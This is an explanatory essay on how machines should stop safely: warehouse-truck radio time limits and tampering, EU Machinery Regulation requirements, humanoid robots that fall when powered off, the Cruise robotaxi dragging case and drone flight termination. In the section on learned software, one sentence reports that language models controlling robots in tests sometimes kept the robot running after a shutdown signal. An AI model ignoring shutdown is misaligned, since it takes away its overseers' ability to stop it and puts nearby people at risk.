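With a limit of 0.5 seconds, the truck may travel for another half second after the last valid message. At 2 metres per second, this can increase its stopping distance from 1.9 metres to 2.9. If the stop message gets through, the truck reacts sooner.

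A shorter limit saves distance but causes more false stops. Suppose the truck works 4,000 hours a year, receives a message every 50 milliseconds and loses 10% of them at random. The chance of losing *n* particular messages in a row is 0.1ⁿ, which gives roughly these results:

| Time limit | Messages lost in a row | Added travel at 2 m/s | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 4 | 0.4 m | 26,000 a year |
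| 0.3 s | 6 | 0.6 m | 260 a year |
| 0.5 s | 10 | 1.0 m | One in about 40 years |
| 1 s | 20 | 2.0 m | Practically none |

A 0.5-second limit is harder to justify than these figures suggest, because real radio losses tend to come in bursts. If a rack blocks the truck's signal for 0.8 seconds five times a day, a 0.5-second limit causes 1,250 false stops over 250 working days. At two minutes each, those stops take up more than 40 hours.

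False stops also affect safety. A load may shift when the truck brakes, and someone may have to walk into the aisle to restart it. Staff who do this five times a day have a reason to bypass the system. Raising the limit to 1 second would end these stops but add another metre of travel. A second aerial would be better. The truck could also slow to 0.5 metres per second near the rack, so that a 1-second limit would add only half a metre, but it would then spend longer in the dead spot.

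### Protection against tampering

Someone who jams the radio can stop a truck of this design but cannot keep it moving. Forging the regular message is more dangerous, because the truck would keep receiving permission to move after the supervisor had pressed stop. The check value does not prevent this, since an attacker can calculate it too, so the transmitter and receiver need to share a secret key. An attacker might also change the truck's software to raise the limit from half a second to 5 seconds, which would let the truck travel 10 metres after losing the signal.

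Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, is new in the Machinery Regulation. It requires that:

- connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, does not lead to a hazardous situation
- software and data critical to the machine's compliance have adequate protection against accidental or intentional corruption, as does hardware that gives access to that software
- the machine can show at any time which software it needs to operate safely
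- the machine collects evidence of interventions in that hardware and software, whether legitimate or not.

Section 1.2.1 adds that, where appropriate to the circumstances and risks, control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that could lead to a hazardous situation. *Combating vulnerabilities with standards* (Stein and Sonnenburg, 2025), an article from Germany's accident insurers, points out that manufacturers must provide this protection from the design stage onwards. Adding it later may require new hardware, for example if a truck's radio cannot handle keyed messages.

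The Regulation does not specify how strong "adequate" protection must be. The Commission's guide chapter from November 2026 explains section 1.1.9 and the related parts of section 1.2.1, but IBF Solutions notes that the chapter is not binding. A European standard, EN 50742, is to provide the technical detail. CENELEC started work on the standard in summer 2024, and according to IBF Solutions it has reached the final draft stage.

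Manufacturers objected to this timetable. CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) warned in January that authorities and companies might interpret the requirements differently, partly because the requirements have to fit with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. It also warned that the standards were not expected until late 2026. A manufacturer that waited for the standard would have almost no time for a redesign before the Regulation applies. This is a fair complaint about proving compliance, but a weaker excuse for leaving out a secret key or a time limit, which engineers knew how to build long before the Regulation.

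### Stops that pass through learned software

Once a stop command reaches the truck, the most direct way for it to stop the motors is through their drives. Many drives have a function called safe torque off, which blocks the pulses that make the motor turn. The truck's spring-applied brakes then close. As with the separate stop circuit described earlier, the driving software cannot prevent this.

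The other route sends the stop command through the software that normally drives the truck. If that software is a neural network that turns camera images and orders into wheel commands, "stop" is one more input. Its training data may include few stop orders, and none given while the truck was carrying a tall load past people. Retraining may also change how the network responds to an order it used to follow reliably. In tests, language models controlling robots have sometimes kept the robot running after someone signalled it to shut down.

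Section 1.2.1 does not prohibit a stop that depends on learned software, but a manufacturer would find it very hard to prove that such a stop meets the section's rules on logic errors and stop commands.

The driving software is still useful in a stop because it may slow the truck more smoothly and keep the load upright. A separate safety controller can allow time for this before it cuts the power. With a fixed delay of 1 second, a truck whose software did not respond to the stop command would travel 2 metres before the brakes closed. If the controller instead measures the speed and cuts the power as soon as the truck fails to slow down for 0.2 seconds, that distance falls to 0.4 metres. This arrangement works because the truck is safe without power.

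### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A humanoid robot must constantly correct its balance to stay upright, so cutting its power makes it fall. If a 60-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules, nearly the kinetic energy of a one-tonne truck moving at 1 metre per second. Someone standing next to the robot may have less than a second to get out of the way.

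Designers have several ways to stop such a robot, each with a serious drawback:

| Way of stopping | Result | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power at once | The robot collapses | It may fall on someone |
| Kneel or sit down, then cut the power | The robot ends in a stable position | Kneeling takes time and needs working balance control |
| Stand still with the power on | The robot stays upright | A fault can set it moving again |
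| Hold it with a frame or tether | The robot cannot fall | It can hardly go anywhere |

Kneeling is the most attractive option for a walking robot. But the robot may be unable to kneel if its balance control is faulty, and that fault may be why someone pressed stop. Designers can limit the danger by cutting the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the robot has knelt, but a robot with a faulty controller can still swing its arms during a 2-second delay. Standing still with the power on is a category 2 stop, which the electrical standard for machines does not allow for emergency stops.

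The existing safety standards offer little help. According to a proposal published by BSI, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, the industrial robot standard does not cover the risks of moving around, and the service robot standard excludes industrial settings. The proposal led to ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, whether they have legs or wheels. Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the working group, says that development began in July 2025 and that the central problem is designing safety systems for machines that can lose stability. ISO lists the standard as a committee draft under review, so its requirements can still change. It covers only industrial uses, not robots in shops, museums and homes.

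A study group of the engineering association IEEE (2025) also named stability as one of three areas where humanoid standards need work, along with classification and human-robot interaction. According to Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, the group called for new ways to test both stability and how robots fall. Tests of falling are useful because a manufacturer that cannot prevent every fall can still make a robot fold up on the spot rather than topple forwards at full length.

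### What happened with humanoid robots in 2025 and 2026

Most accounts of humanoid accidents come from short news items and videos. The OECD's incident monitor collects them, but an AI system writes its summaries, so the details may be unreliable. Even so, the cases show that the right way to stop a robot depends on its position.

In spring 2025, a Unitree H1 humanoid hanging from a test frame in a Chinese factory began to thrash. heise online's *Malfunction* reports that engineers switched it off before it hurt anyone. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) attributes the movements to badly tuned software that was trying to rebalance the robot, and says only a complete power shutdown brought it under control. Cutting the power was right here because the frame kept the robot from falling.

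In a similar video posted that summer, an H1 hanging from a crane thrashed until the crane collapsed, narrowly missing technicians, according to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025). The man who posted the video said his team had run a whole-body control program while the robot's feet were off the ground. VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* notes that nobody has independently verified the clip. His explanation is plausible, since a balance program is designed to make corrections by pushing against a floor.

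A third robot, a smaller Unitree G1, lost its balance in front of a crowd, and a man who was apparently its operator tried to catch it. Landymore reports for Futurism that the robot thrashed on the ground and hit him in the nose. Once a robot is lying down, cutting the power is again the best response because the robot has little further to fall. A robot could use its own sensors to choose between kneeling and switching off, but it will choose wrongly if those sensors are faulty.

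Humanoid robots have also hurt members of the public. One collided with an elderly spectator in Chengdu (OECD, *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns*, 2026). In August 2026, a Unitree robot performing martial arts at a museum in Hubei kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth (OECD, *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China*, 2026). A kick takes a fraction of a second, so an attendant with a stop button could not be expected to prevent the injury, but keeping the girl farther from the robot would have. That same month, robots lost control and ran into barriers during preparations for robot events in Beijing, and the reported damage was to property (OECD, *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events*, 2026).

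In the EU, exhibitors may show a machine that does not meet the Machinery Regulation if a visible sign states that it does not comply. Article 4 still requires adequate measures to protect people during demonstrations. For a robot that kicks or may fall, the obvious measure is a barrier further away than the robot can reach, stumble or topple.

Several essential requirements make it difficult to sell a humanoid robot for work among people. Section 1.3.1 requires a machine to be stable enough to avoid falling, but leaves open whether balance that depends on a working controller counts. Section 1.2.6, which is stricter than any rule on stop buttons, requires that an interruption of the power supply not lead to a hazardous situation. A robot that falls on a worker when its battery connection fails would not comply. The manufacturer could add a reserve battery so that the robot can still kneel,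 or keep people out of its reach. It could also argue that the state of the art allows nothing better, but that argument is weak as long as a fence would solve the problem.

### Cars that look for a safer place to stop

A car that stops immediately in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a pile-up. Rules for automated vehicles therefore require a minimal risk manoeuvre, which stops the vehicle in a way meant to reduce the danger in traffic. The stable, stopped state it reaches is called a minimal risk condition.

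UN Regulation No 157 covers cars that keep their lane by themselves while a driver is available. The car prompts the driver to take over and, if the driver does not respond, normally waits at least 10 seconds before starting an automatic stop. It then brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared unless harder braking is needed. Stopping from 130 km/h at that rate takes 9 seconds and 163 metres, which gives traffic behind time to react.

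The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, use the same braking figure and require the vehicle to stop in the safest possible place. The vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition only after its own checks or a human operator have confirmed that the cause of the manoeuvre is gone. Both sets of rules let a vehicle keep moving for a while to reach a better place to stop. Whether this is safer depends on how accurately the vehicle assesses its situation.

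### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, showed what can happen when that understanding is wrong. A car with a human driver hit a woman on a pedestrian crossing and threw her into the taxi's path. Cruise (2024) later published two investigations, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined them into a single timeline:

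| Time after the taxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The taxi hits the woman at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The taxi comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see it already pulling over |
| 5.8 s | The taxi registers a wheel problem, caused by her legs, and begins to stop |
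| 8.8 s | It stops for good, about 6 metres further on |

If the taxi had stayed where it first stopped, it would not have dragged her. Exponent traced the second movement to two errors. First, the taxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and its programmed response to a side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane. The correct classification would have triggered an emergency stop. Second, the taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place. One of its cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout.

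The remote staff could do little. The second movement lasted 7 seconds, and they may have been connected only for the last 4. If a staff member had reacted in 2.7 seconds, the average time drivers need to take back control, the stop order would have come about a second before the taxi stopped by itself. Koopman argues that the taxi should have needed permission from the remote centre before it moved at all. That would be much easier for the staff, since a slow answer would only leave the taxi standing.

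The taxi's software was trying to reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that, despite the name, such a condition need not carry the lowest possible risk. It is also unclear whether the EU's rule on leaving that condition would have helped, because the taxi had not yet reached it when it first stopped. Exponent found no hardware or software faults that contributed to the collision, so the taxi might well have passed its own checks even though it had misjudged the collision.

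Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars. Fortune (2023) reports that the new software keeps them stationary in similar cases. A car that stays put after every bump will sometimes block an ambulance or get hit from behind. But Exponent notes that an alert driver who felt an impact would have investigated before driving on, and after possible contact with a person, blocking a lane is usually less risky than moving the car.

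Even at low speed, a warehouse truck can injure someone by moving after a collision. If its bumper touches something and the software classifies it as a box, the truck may back away while a worker's foot is under the wheel. The truck should stay still until someone has looked.

### Ending a drone's flight

A drone in the air cannot stand still without power. Drones fall under EU aviation law, whose product rules, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945, cover stopping more precisely than the machinery rules do for robots. Class C5 drones, which pilots may fly in populated areas over ground they control, must have a reliable and predictable way to end the flight that is independent of the automatic flight control. This system must force the drone down, prevent it from flying sideways under power and reduce the effect of the impact, for example with a parachute.

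Suppose a drone is flying at 5 metres per second, 50 metres up, when its pilot ends the flight. If the motors stop and nothing slows the fall, it hits the ground after 3.2 seconds at about 31 metres per second, 16 metres further on. A parachute that lowers it at 5 metres per second cuts the energy of the impact to about a fortieth. But the descent takes 10 seconds, and a wind of 5 metres per second carries the drone 50 metres in that time. The parachute makes a hit less harmful but enlarges the area that the pilot must keep clear of people.

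A drone must have a reliable way to regain a lost radio link or end the flight safely. A drone that loses contact may therefore fly home by itself, as long as the pilot has a separate way to bring it down if the flight control fails. Humanoid robots do not yet have a separate way to stop safely if the balance control fails, because kneeling and standing both rely on it.

### Stopping at once or reaching a safe state

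The best argument for cutting motion at once is that it does not require the machine to assess its situation. People press stop because something has gone wrong, often with the sensors or software that a longer manoeuvre would rely on. The Cruise taxi's software used the same mistaken assessment to determine that a manoeuvre was needed and to choose one. An immediate stop is also easier to test, since engineers can measure how far a truck rolls but cannot test every place it might park.

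Opponents of immediate stopping argue that a drone needs power to hover and a humanoid needs it to stand. Supporters could reply that people should stay clear of such machines. Keeping people away is reasonable when a robot is demonstrating kicks in a museum, but it would rule out most of the work companies want humanoids to do.

The legal texts contain something for each side:

| Rule | For stopping at once | For a safe state |
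|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop (section 1.2.4.3) | As quickly as possible | Without creating additional risks; protective movements where necessary |
| Remote-controlled machinery (section 3.3.3) | Automatically and immediately | Braking must be safe under all permitted conditions |
| Supervisory function (section 3.2.4) | The supervisor can stop the machine | The supervisor can move it to a safe position and a safe state |
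| Loss of power or connection (section 1.2.6) | Nothing may block a stop command already given | The loss itself must not create a hazard |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A stop button or similar procedure | The system halts in a safe state |

Together, the texts make safety the aim and a prompt stop the normal way to achieve it. None requires the machine to stop all motion regardless of the consequences. The emergency stop must end the "hazardous process", and when a humanoid is standing over someone, the hazard includes the machine falling. But section 1.2.4.3 allows protective movements only "where necessary", so a manufacturer that wants its machine to keep moving after a stop command must justify that movement in the risk assessment, and convenience or a clear aisle is not enough.

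Such reasons are rare for the warehouse truck, because it is stable, its brakes close without power, and a stationary truck in an aisle seldom endangers anyone. A humanoid's manufacturer has a much better reason to let it kneel first, but must also assume that kneeling will sometimes fail. Until a robot can fall without hurting anyone, people need to stay farther away than it can reach when it topples.
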